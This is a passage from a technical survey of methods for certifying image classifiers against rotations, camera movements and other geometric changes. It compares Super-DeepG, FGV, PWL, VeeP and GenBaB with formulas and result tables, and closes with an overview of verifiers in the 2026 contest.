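The new fit relies on the fact that a best line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise one could move it closer. Suppose the lower line for the example pixel touches the first sample, 0.98 at 0.1 radians. To stay below the other four, its slope can be at most −0.1, −0.2, −0.475 and −0.9 respectively, so −0.9 is the steepest limit and the best choice. This gives 1.07 − 0.9φ, the same line that the linear program found. Super-DeepG makes this calculation for every sample and every pixel at once, and keeps the line with the smallest average distance. (The developers' printed formula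 swaps the cases for samples before and after the average angle, which would choose the wrong slope.)

With two parameters, as in translation, the best plane touches three samples, so the program tries every group of three. Ten samples make 120 groups, but 1,000 would make 166 million. Ten are enough, since using more brought no major improvement in the certified rate, even on pieces 6 degrees wide.

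For the correction, Super-DeepG cuts the range into N equal intervals from the start and evaluates the error at all their centres in one pass. The number it needs is

N ≥ L × width / (2 × tolerance).

With L = 4.5, a width of 0.785 and a tolerance of 0.02, the example pixel needs 89 intervals. DeepG's search might need fewer, but it must process them one after another.

The results match DeepG's or improve on them. The table uses the networks of Balunović and colleagues and 100 images for each row.

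| Images and change | Split width | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 1° | 98%, 211 s | 98%, 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 1° | 65%, 2,390 s | 65%, 1.90 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling up to 1% | 1% | 69%, 248 s | 75%, 0.20 s |
| MNIST, translation up to 1 pixel each way | 0.2 pixels | 98%, 461 s | 98%, 1.34 s |

The speed-up of several hundred times comes partly from hardware. DeepG cannot compute its lines on a graphics processor, so Super-DeepG's developers ran it on a 20-core processor, where it was slower than in the DeepG paper. They ran Super-DeepG on an NVIDIA V100. On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG also used 10 samples per pixel instead of 1,000, and with 1,000 the rotation took 7.58 seconds.

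### Twenty pieces against ten million

FGV ran on the same V100, so it is the fairer comparison. The Super-DeepG paper tested FGV on the CIFAR-10 network from the table above, which classifies 74 of the 100 unrotated images correctly, and repeated the test with narrower and narrower pieces.

| Method | Split width | Pieces | Certified rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 10,000 | 6% | 0.57 s |
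| FGV | 0.0002° | 100,000 | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 1 million | 23% | 44.4 s |
| FGV | 0.000002° | 10 million | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 20 | 65% | 1.90 s |

Super-DeepG certified almost three times as many images as FGV, using one piece for every 500,000 of FGV's. The difference in computing time is smaller, because each piece takes Super-DeepG about 0.1 seconds and FGV about 0.00004 seconds. In total time, Super-DeepG was 233 times as fast as FGV at FGV's narrowest split width.

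The team describes this, not quite accurately, as a network without geometric training. Balunović and colleagues had trained it on rotated images with pixel noise from an attack, but had not trained it to keep interval bounds narrow.

FGV uses interval bounds for both the pixels and the network, so the table alone can't show which of the two limits it. In the earlier DeepG experiment, interval bounds on the pixels and linear bounds in the network certified 21 of the 74 images with the same pieces as DeepG. FGV needed a million pieces to certify a similar number, so interval bounds inside the network greatly increase the splitting required. Replacing the interval pixel bounds with DeepG's linear ones raised the number from 21 to 65 with the same network verifier, so the pixel bounds matter too.

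FGV's plateau at 23 percent is odd, because interval bounds approach the exact scores as a piece shrinks to a single angle, and Super-DeepG's proofs show that at least 65 of the images are classified correctly at every angle. FGV's rate should therefore rise eventually, though perhaps only at widths too small to be practical. Rounding is another possible cause. At the narrowest width, the source point of a corner pixel moves by less than a millionth of a pixel, which is about the precision of 32-bit numbers the size of its coordinates. However, on an MNIST network FGV stopped at 70 percent with pieces over a hundred times as wide, where rounding should matter much less. Super-DeepG certified 98 percent on that network with 60 pieces.

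### Networks that suit FGV, and larger images

On the networks trained for FGV, where the team matched the certified rates, the picture changes. Each row covers 10,000 images:

| Images and change | Certified, FGV and Super-DeepG | Pieces, FGV | Pieces, Super-DeepG | Time, FGV | Time, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 94.2% and 94.3% | 240 | 30 | 0.002 s | 0.17 s |
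| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 63.2% and 63.1% | 100,000 | 1,600 | 1.04 s | 0.97 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, rotation up to 5° | 13.1% and 13.0% | 10,000 | 125 | 0.79 s | 1.28 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, shear up to 2% | 18.7% and 19.4% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.17 s | 0.54 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, scaling up to 2% | 15.2% and 15.9% | 2,000 | 40 | 0.16 s | 0.48 s |

With its tighter bounds, Super-DeepG always needed far fewer pieces than FGV in these experiments, but FGV was faster in four of the five rows, most clearly on MNIST. Whether tighter bounds save time depends on how many pieces the looser bounds need.

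In the CIFAR-10 row, Super-DeepG needed 1,600 pieces for 63 percent on this network, but only 20 for 65 percent on the noise-trained one. This is surprising, because a network whose training favours narrow ranges ought to need fewer pieces. Super-DeepG can use either CROWN or the looser CROWN-IBP inside the network, and a different choice for each network could explain the result.

The team also tried a Tiny ImageNet classifier from the 2024 verification contest. It had not been trained for geometric changes, and it correctly classified 59 of the 100 unmodified test images.

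| Change | FGV's best rate | Pieces and time | Super-DeepG's rate | Pieces and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 5° | 10% | 50,000, 10 s | 18% | 500, 3.7 s |
| Shear up to 2% | 47% | 40,000, 9 s | 48% | 133, 3.2 s |
| Scaling up to 2% | 35% | 57,000, 13 s | 36% | 200, 4.3 s |

For rotation, FGV ran out of memory at the next narrower width, so its rate might have risen further on a machine with more memory. For shear and scaling, it came within one image of Super-DeepG without help from training. These two changes are much smaller than the rotation. Scaling by 2 percent moves the corner of a 64-by-64-pixel image by less than a pixel, while rotating by 5 degrees moves it by almost four.

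### Better lines or narrower pieces

PWL and Super-DeepG add work to different parts of the calculation, so comparing them shows where the extra work helps more. The test again uses MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, on 100 digits, 98 of which the network classifies correctly.

| Method | Split width | Pieces | Certified rate | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWL with VENUS | 6° | 10 | 91% | 28.3 s |
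| Super-DeepG | 6° | 10 | 86% | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 60 | 98% | 0.40 s |

At equal widths, PWL certifies five more digits, three because of VENUS and two because of the second line. Cutting each 6-degree piece into six certifies twelve more, which is every remaining digit. It also takes less time, because the lines on narrow pieces need fewer samples and correction intervals. Super-DeepG used 1,000 samples and 14,500 intervals for each 6-degree piece, but needed only 10 samples and 250 intervals for each 1-degree piece.

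PWL's numbers come from Batten and colleagues, because the Super-DeepG team could not run PWL, which depends on a mixed-integer verifier. The published times come from a processor without a graphics card, so the certified rates are safer to compare than the times. Nobody has reported PWL's rate with 1-degree pieces, but it could hardly be lower than with 6-degree pieces, so the two methods would probably tie on this network.

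The ranking could change with more parameters. Six times as many pieces is manageable for one angle. With four parameters, cutting each range into six makes 1,296 times as many, and a second line might then tighten the bounds with less computation.

### A perturbation layer with its own bounds

Super-DeepG bounds the whole rotation at once, but it is also a perturbation layer, so its approach differs less than it sounds from putting a layer in front of the network. It is a custom operation in auto_LiRPA that users place before their classifier. The composite network takes an angle as its input, as with Semantify-NN.

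auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, a page of the software's documentation, explains how to add such an operation. The user writes the calculation as a function with a name, so that it appears in the network's graph as a single node. A separate class supplies the node's bounds, and a small table tells the software which class belongs to which name. For rotation, the node turns an angle into an image, and the class returns the two lines for each pixel. CROWN works backward through the classifier as usual. When it reaches the node, it replaces each pixel with one of its lines and has a linear function of the angle.

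If the rotation consisted of standard operations instead, the graph would contain a node for each sine, product and maximum, and the software would bound them one by one. Both versions compute the same images and differ only in whether the verifier bounds the rotation as one operation or as many. A custom node would not tighten the bounds for brightness, because the ordinary bounds are already exact.

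Supplying custom bounds is risky because CROWN relies on the lines that the class returns, so a mistake in them can invalidate a proof without any sign. The limit L on how fast a pixel can change is the delicate part, since an L that is too small would make the shift too small. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), which extends PWL, lists two corrections to this part of PWL's code: a half-pixel offset in the slopes, and some angles that the search for the steepest slope had left out. These corrections may not change any published results, but Super-DeepG takes its L from PWL's code, so its L would be worth checking too.

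### Pictures with several moving objects

All these methods rotate the whole image, but in most scenes objects move separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) therefore gives each object its own image and its own linear bounds from DeepG.

The tests use three simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, an arm with two links. A six-layer network takes a picture of the machine as input and outputs the next action. The verifier starts with a range of possible states, such as a first link angle of 45 to 50 degrees and a second of 10 to 13, and computes a region that contains every state the machine can reach in the next step. Repeating this gives regions for later steps.

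Each object comes with a mask, which is 1 where the object covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. With one object, a pixel of the finished picture is

(1 − mask) × background + mask × object.

DeepG bounds the moving mask and the moving object by linear functions of the object's own parameters. For the second link of Acrobot, these are its angle and the two coordinates of the joint at the end of the first link. The formula then multiplies two varying quantities, and CROWN bounds these products as separate operations, starting from DeepG's linear bounds instead of plain intervals. This split makes sense because bounding operations separately loosens the result most during interpolation, which DeepG handles, and only a few products remain.

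Bounding a 100-by-100-pixel colour picture took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The regions stayed useful for several steps but grew steadily, most of all for the angle of Acrobot's second link. They also tended to be looser for larger pictures, but each picture size had its own trained controller, so the cause could be the controllers instead of the picture size.

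The method requires knowing which objects are in the scene, how each one moves with the machine's state, and how the state changes after an action. A simulator provides all of this, but a real camera does not.

### A camera that turns or moves

When a camera moves, a flat object such as a road sign changes shape in the picture. Its near side grows and its far side shrinks, which no combination of rotation, scaling, shear and translation can reproduce. A homography describes the change exactly for a flat scene, computing each source coordinate as one linear function of the pixel's position divided by another.

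*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, from the aircraft company Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, applies PWL to such changes. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance d from the image centre takes its value from the distance

f × tan(ψ + arctan(d/f)),

where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 40 and a turn of 5 degrees, the source point lies 3.5 pixels away for a pixel at the centre and 4.2 pixels away for one at d = 16. The picture therefore stretches as it slides.

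Adapting the method took little more than this formula and a new limit on its slope, because the fit uses only sampled pixel values. The tangent goes to infinity at some angle, so no slope limit exists there, but in the experiments this happens only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the tested range.

The new version also improves PWL by using two lines both above and below, instead of two on only one side, and by processing pixels in parallel. For ordinary rotations of 5 degrees on CIFAR-10, these changes cut the time to compute the lines from 910 to 99 seconds per image. At 20 degrees, the time fell less, from 891 to 531 seconds, and the area between the lines shrank by 7 percent.

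The main experiment used contest networks, 100 images from each collection, and VENUS. These are the certified rates for turns of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to one metre, in one direction only:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (turning about the line of sight) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning sideways) | 25% | 7% | 0% |
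| Forward or back | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Up or down | 53% | 24% | 0% |

Roll is an ordinary rotation of the picture, and sideways movement is a shear in this set-up. Training often includes such changes, which may be why these two rates are the highest. On the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 queries timed out, so that column partly reflects the verifier's limits.

The paper attributes the low rates to weaknesses in the networks. That is surely true of some of them, but the experiment did not split the ranges, so some proofs may have failed because of the gap between the lines. The rates for yaw on MNIST fall from 76 percent at 1 degree to 25 percent at 5 and zero at 10. In the rotation tests, narrowing the pieces from 6 degrees to 1 alone raised Super-DeepG's rate from 86 to 98 percent on one network. Using five 1-degree pieces for yaw might well certify more than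 25 percent of the digits at 5 degrees. An attack bound for each movement would also have helped by showing how many of the uncertified images have a misclassified view.

The same caution applies to the case study, a network for pilots that detects whether the runway is visible during an approach. VENUS certified 16 percent of the test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for turns of 1 degree. This network had no robustness training, so real errors are likely. But 10 centimetres is a tiny movement for an aircraft on approach, and if the network really failed at that scale on most images, rendering a few shifted views would easily reveal it.

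## Letting the verifier choose the splits

Semantify-NN, FGV and Super-DeepG all cut the parameter range into equal pieces, so every piece must be as narrow as the hardest part of the range requires. This wastes computation because the margin varies along the range. For example, it may be large near the original image and small at an angle where one digit starts to look like another, and only the part with the small margin needs narrow pieces.

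Suppose a parameter t runs from 0 to 1 and the true margin is 1 − 0.9t. On a piece of width w, let the verifier's lower bound be the smallest true margin on that piece minus w. The last piece ends where the margin is 0.1, so it must be narrower than 0.1 for the bound to be positive, and so 11 equal pieces are needed. But the first piece could be 0.52 wide, because the margin at t = 0.52 is still 0.532. Four pieces are enough if they end at 0.52, 0.79, 0.94 and 1.

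These widths aren't known in advance. One way to find suitable ones is to try the proof on the whole range and halve every piece on which it fails. Here the proof fails on [0, 1], then succeeds on [0, 0.5] but fails on [0.5, 1], so the splitting continues towards the difficult end.

| Method | Proved pieces | Failed attempts | Verifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pieces | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Halving after each failure | 5 | 4 | 9 |
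| Widest provable piece each time | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Halving a range until the verifier proves n pieces involves n − 1 failed runs, so the failures nearly double the number of runs. Splitting the range into equal pieces avoids these failures only if someone chooses a suitable width beforehand.

### Predicting the next step

VeeP, a program by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, is designed to get close to the last row of the table. It starts at the original image and moves along the range. At each step it predicts the best width for the next piece and passes that piece to an existing verifier. It moves on if the verifier succeeds in proving the piece robust, and otherwise tries a narrower piece from the same starting point.

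The prediction rests on two quantities. The velocity V is the width of the piece divided by the time the proof took, or zero if the proof failed. The sensitivity S is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other class's score, so a positive S means a proof. From measurements with three verifiers, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen concluded that simple curves fit both quantities well:

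V(w) = a·w·exp(−b·w)

S(w) = A + B·exp(C·w)

V includes an exponential because wide pieces on large networks can trigger extra refinement steps, which take time. S falls faster as w grows because more neurons become unstable. VeeP chooses the width with the highest predicted velocity among those with a positive predicted sensitivity.

Fitting the curve for S requires three points. The point at w = 0 is the margin of the image at the current starting position, which one ordinary pass through the network computes. The other two come from the last two steps, shifted by the change in the starting margin since then. VeeP then slightly reduces the predicted width for safety and checks it against recent failures.

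Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen show the start of a run on a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. The classifier, AlexNetTiny, has 444,000 neurons, and the goal is to prove that its answer holds for brightness shifts from 0 to 0.2. The times below are calculated from the widths and velocities, assuming the velocities are per second.

| Step | Width | Margin at the start | Sensitivity | Time |
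|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preset width) | 0.0001 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 31 s |
| 2 (preset width) | 0.001 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 34 s |
| 3 (predicted width) | 0.0028 | 1.52 | 0.01 | 32 s |

The third piece was almost as wide as it could be, since its sensitivity was barely positive. For the fourth, suppose the starting margin is still about 1.52. The three points are then 1.52 at width 0, 1.39 at 0.001 and 0.01 at 0.0028, and the curve through them is

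S(w) = 1.58 − 0.058·exp(1180w).

It reaches zero at a width of about 0.0028, and VeeP chose 0.0025. The velocity hardly mattered in this run because each proof took about half a minute whatever the width, which made the widest provable piece the fastest choice too.

At that pace, a range of 0.2 takes about 80 pieces and 43 minutes. Each piece is narrower than one grey level. A brightness layer without clipping is exact, so the classifier must be the reason the pieces have to be so narrow, and a better encoding of brightness would not help.

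VeeP stops when the proof fails on a piece only 0.00001 wide, on the assumption that the piece contains a wrong answer. Everything proved up to that point remains valid, but the classifier may be robust beyond it. VeeP also starts each piece from the already changed image. This is harmless for brightness, but a version for rotation, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen did not test, would have to start each piece from the original image to avoid repeated blurring.

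### How much time prediction saves

They tested brightness, hue, saturation and lightness, and also brightness and contrast together, using perturbation layers in the style of Semantify-NN. The verifier was GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly. The target in each test was the attack bound found by grid search, so 100 percent means that the proven bound matches the attack bound. The table gives averages over 50 images, and most tests had a 90-minute limit.

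| Network and change | VeeP | Halving | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, brightness | 100%, 0.5 min | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 4.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, brightness | 100%, 7.9 min | 100%, 32 min | 89%, 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny, hue | 99%, 28 min | 62%, 59 min | 77%, 49 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, hue | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny, lightness | 93%, 65 min | 17%, 83 min | 52%, 71 min |

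Over the 14 combinations of network and change, VeeP covered 96 percent of the range up to the attack bound in 29 minutes on average. Halving covered 74 percent in 54 minutes, and equal splitting covered 73 percent in 62 minutes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen combine the results for halving and equal splitting in their abstract, as 73 percent within 58 minutes. On the MNIST network in the table, halving also covered the whole range but took more than twice as long as VeeP. On large networks, where a range needs many pieces and each piece takes a long time, halving often fell well short of the attack bound within the time limit. With eight graphics processors and three hours per image, VeeP covered 93 percent of the lightness range on the full AlexNet, which has 600,000 neurons, while halving covered 3 percent.

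The comparison somewhat favored equal splitting. Before timing began, the researchers measured the widest provable piece at several places in each range and used the smallest of these widths throughout. In ordinary use, finding that width would also take time.

In a second experiment, without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as halving and 10.2 times as fast as equal splitting. It took 1.2 times as long as an ideal method that gets the best width for every step from a grid search, not counting the search time. Halving's extra runs roughly account for the factor of 4.4. Failures double the number of runs, and the pieces that are proved can be almost half as wide as they could be, which can double it again. A much simpler rule, which the experiments don't include, might therefore achieve a good part of VeeP's gain. For example, it could try the last successful width first, then widen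 it after a proof and narrow it after a failure.

VeeP has a disadvantage on graphics processors because each prediction depends on the results of earlier steps, while equal pieces can be processed in parallel in large batches. On small networks, where one piece uses only part of the processor's capacity, batching could matter more for speed than the number of pieces.

### Cutting the parameter or cutting the neurons

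Halving is a simple form of branch and bound, the method behind most of today's strongest verifiers. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes branch and bound as a bounding method combined with a branching method that splits a problem into smaller ones. The search finishes a subproblem when its lower bound is positive and stops entirely when it finds a counterexample.

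A verifier can branch on the input, as in parameter splitting, or on a neuron. To branch on an unstable ReLU, it handles positive and negative inputs to the neuron as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its bounds are exact. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* describes input splitting as inefficient for high-dimensional inputs and ReLU splitting as far more efficient. Pixel boxes usually have high dimension, so halving one pixel's range barely changes the problem.

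When a composite network has only one parameter, splitting the parameter's range can produce far fewer cases than branching on neurons. As the parameter moves along its range, each neuron's input traces a curve, and the neuron switches where that curve crosses zero. Ten neurons that each switch once divide the range into at most 11 stretches. Branching on the same ten neurons creates up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of cases. Most of these are impossible, but the verifier has to rule them out. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* notes that the search tree grows exponentially and that verifiers rely heavily on heuristics to remove impossible cases.

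A cut in the parameter range also tightens the bounds on every pixel and neuron at once, while a branch on one ReLU directly tightens only that neuron's bounds. To save time, α,β-CROWN does not recompute the other neurons' bounds after such a branch. Branching on the classifier's neurons also does not tighten loose pixel bounds from a rotation layer. Only a cut in the angle range or a branch inside that layer can do so.

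### When there are more parameters

Input splitting loses this advantage quickly as parameters are added. With k pieces per parameter, d parameters give k^d cells. If every parameter needed 80 pieces and each cell took 32 seconds, as in the AlexNetTiny run, the times would be:

| Parameters | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 43 minutes |
| 2 | 6,400 | 57 hours |
| 3 | 512,000 | 190 days |

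Choosing the widths well makes k smaller but does not change the exponent. VeeP took 7.9 minutes on one graphics processor for brightness alone on ResNetTiny, but 73 minutes on eight processors for brightness and contrast together. That is up to 74 times as much computing, even though the target for each parameter was smaller and VeeP reached only 96 percent of it. Halving reached 49 percent of the target and equal splitting 30 percent, both in about twice VeeP's time.

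With two parameters, VeeP covers the rectangle of parameter values with squares, row by row. In an example with an MNIST digit, brightness and contrast each go up to 0.08, and the first square is 0.018 wide. VeeP fills the bottom row along the brightness axis, then starts the next row at a contrast of 0.018. Squares keep the prediction simple because there is only one width to predict, but they are wasteful when one parameter needs finer splits than the other. If brightness needs 100 pieces and contrast only two, 200 rectangles would be enough, while squares of the smaller width would take 10,000.

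A branch-and-bound verifier could avoid this by splitting whichever parameter improves the bound most. Even so, input splitting becomes infeasible as the number of inputs grows, and the bias field, with 16, already has too many.

### Branching on sines and products

Most early branch-and-bound verifiers could branch only on ReLUs, which is of little use for a layer made of sines, products and divisions. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branching to such operations. Its method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN and can split the range of any value that enters a nonlinear operation. For a product it can split either factor, and if a value enters several operations, one split tightens the bounds on all of them.

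For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 3, a cut at 0 removes the error completely, while a cut at the midpoint, 1, leaves the kink at 0 inside one of the pieces. A sine has no cut that does this, so for each possible range GenBaB searches for the cut that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines. It does this once per network, before verification begins, and stores the results in a table. The search took 112 seconds for a network with sines and about 12 minutes for the most complicated networks.

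GenBaB must also choose which value to cut. Computing the full bound for every candidate would take too long, so it stores linear bounds on each candidate value in terms of the network's input. After a trial cut, it recomputes only the bounding lines of the operations that take the value as input, then uses the stored bounds to go directly back to the network's input. This estimates how much the cut would help.

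Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers with small pixel noise, after removing images that plain CROWN could prove and images with a known counterexample. On a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sines in place of ReLUs, α,β-CROWN proved 4 of 100 cases without splitting and 60 with GenBaB. Most of the gain came from how GenBaB chooses which values to split. A simpler method of choosing values, with every split at the midpoint, proved 9 cases. Switching to GenBaB's method of choosing raised that to 56, and its better split points added the last four.

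Branching on other operations helped much less in networks that also contain ReLUs. The table includes two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers that multiply and divide internally, and a network for planning power generation whose constraints involve sines, products and squares.

| Network | No branching | Branching on ReLUs only | GenBaB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 3 attention heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
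| Transformer with 6 attention heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Power generation | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

A rotation layer in front of a ReLU classifier would also mix both kinds of operation. But the angle is the input to the sine and cosine, so splitting that input is the same as parameter splitting. One such split tightens the bounds on all the pixels, whereas splitting a single interpolation weight would mainly help the one pixel that uses it. GenBaB's more general splits are therefore probably of limited use for rotation alone, and more promising for layers with too many parameters to split.

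### What the verifiers of 2026 can handle

The 2026 verification contest gives a good overview of the available tools. According to the developers' descriptions in the report of Ladner and colleagues, they split problems in different ways:

| Tool | Place | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Branch and bound on general nonlinear operations through GenBaB |
| Vibecheck | 2 | Branch and bound on a graphics processor |
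| PyRAT | 3 | Inputs for small problems, ReLUs for larger networks |
| CORA | 6 | Inputs and neurons at the same time |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108. Their supported operations differ more than their scores suggest. α,β-CROWN's description lists trigonometric functions and general computation graphs, while Bright, in seventh place, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

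The contest also included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Some of this difference arises because α,β-CROWN entered more benchmarks and uses other techniques, but much of it is probably due to branching.

Several benchmarks use composite networks with low-dimensional inputs. In one, a trained generator turns a distance and four noise values into a picture of a vehicle, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. In another, a generator with four inputs supplies pictures to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Both use a learned image generator in place of a perturbation layer.

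In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera in a room moves along one axis or turns about another, so there is only one parameter. But the benchmark's designers computed each pixel's range in advance and gave the tools only the resulting pixel box, which has 5,376 inputs. The tools therefore can't split the camera's movement or use the fact that all the pixels depend on it. The ranges of camera movement are also tiny, for example 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees.

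None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains a rotation layer. We also found no test elsewhere of a current complete verifier on a rotation layer built from standard operations. (A complete verifier is an exact one, like Marabou. With sines in the layer, no finite number of cuts makes the problem exactly linear, so branch and bound can be sure to finish a proof only if the true margin stays above zero by some amount.) The closest published experiments each lack one part of this combination:

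- *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses VENUS, a complete verifier, but gives it dedicated transformation bounds instead of a layer. On CIFAR-10, computing those bounds took an average of 1,859 seconds, against 41 seconds for VENUS itself, so splitting the range further would be expensive.
- Cohen and colleagues place rotation in front of the network as a layer, but as a single custom operation, and they verify it with CROWN or CROWN-IBP on equal pieces.
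- *Abstract Rendering* (2025) does bound an image change operation by operation. It carries linear bounds through each step of a program that draws a three-dimensional scene for a moving camera, with scenes of more than 100,000 elements, but its aim is to bound the picture.

The missing experiment looks feasible. In Mohapatra and colleagues' MNIST test, the rotation layer worked well with sub-intervals of about 0.06 degrees. Covering 60 degrees at that width takes 1,000 sub-intervals, compared with the 60 that Super-DeepG needed on a different network. A thousand is not many for a verifier that processes subproblems in batches on a GPU, and adaptive splitting could reduce the number where the margin is large. CIFAR-10 would be the harder test, because a single pass through Semantify-NN's layer certified less than 0.01 degrees there.
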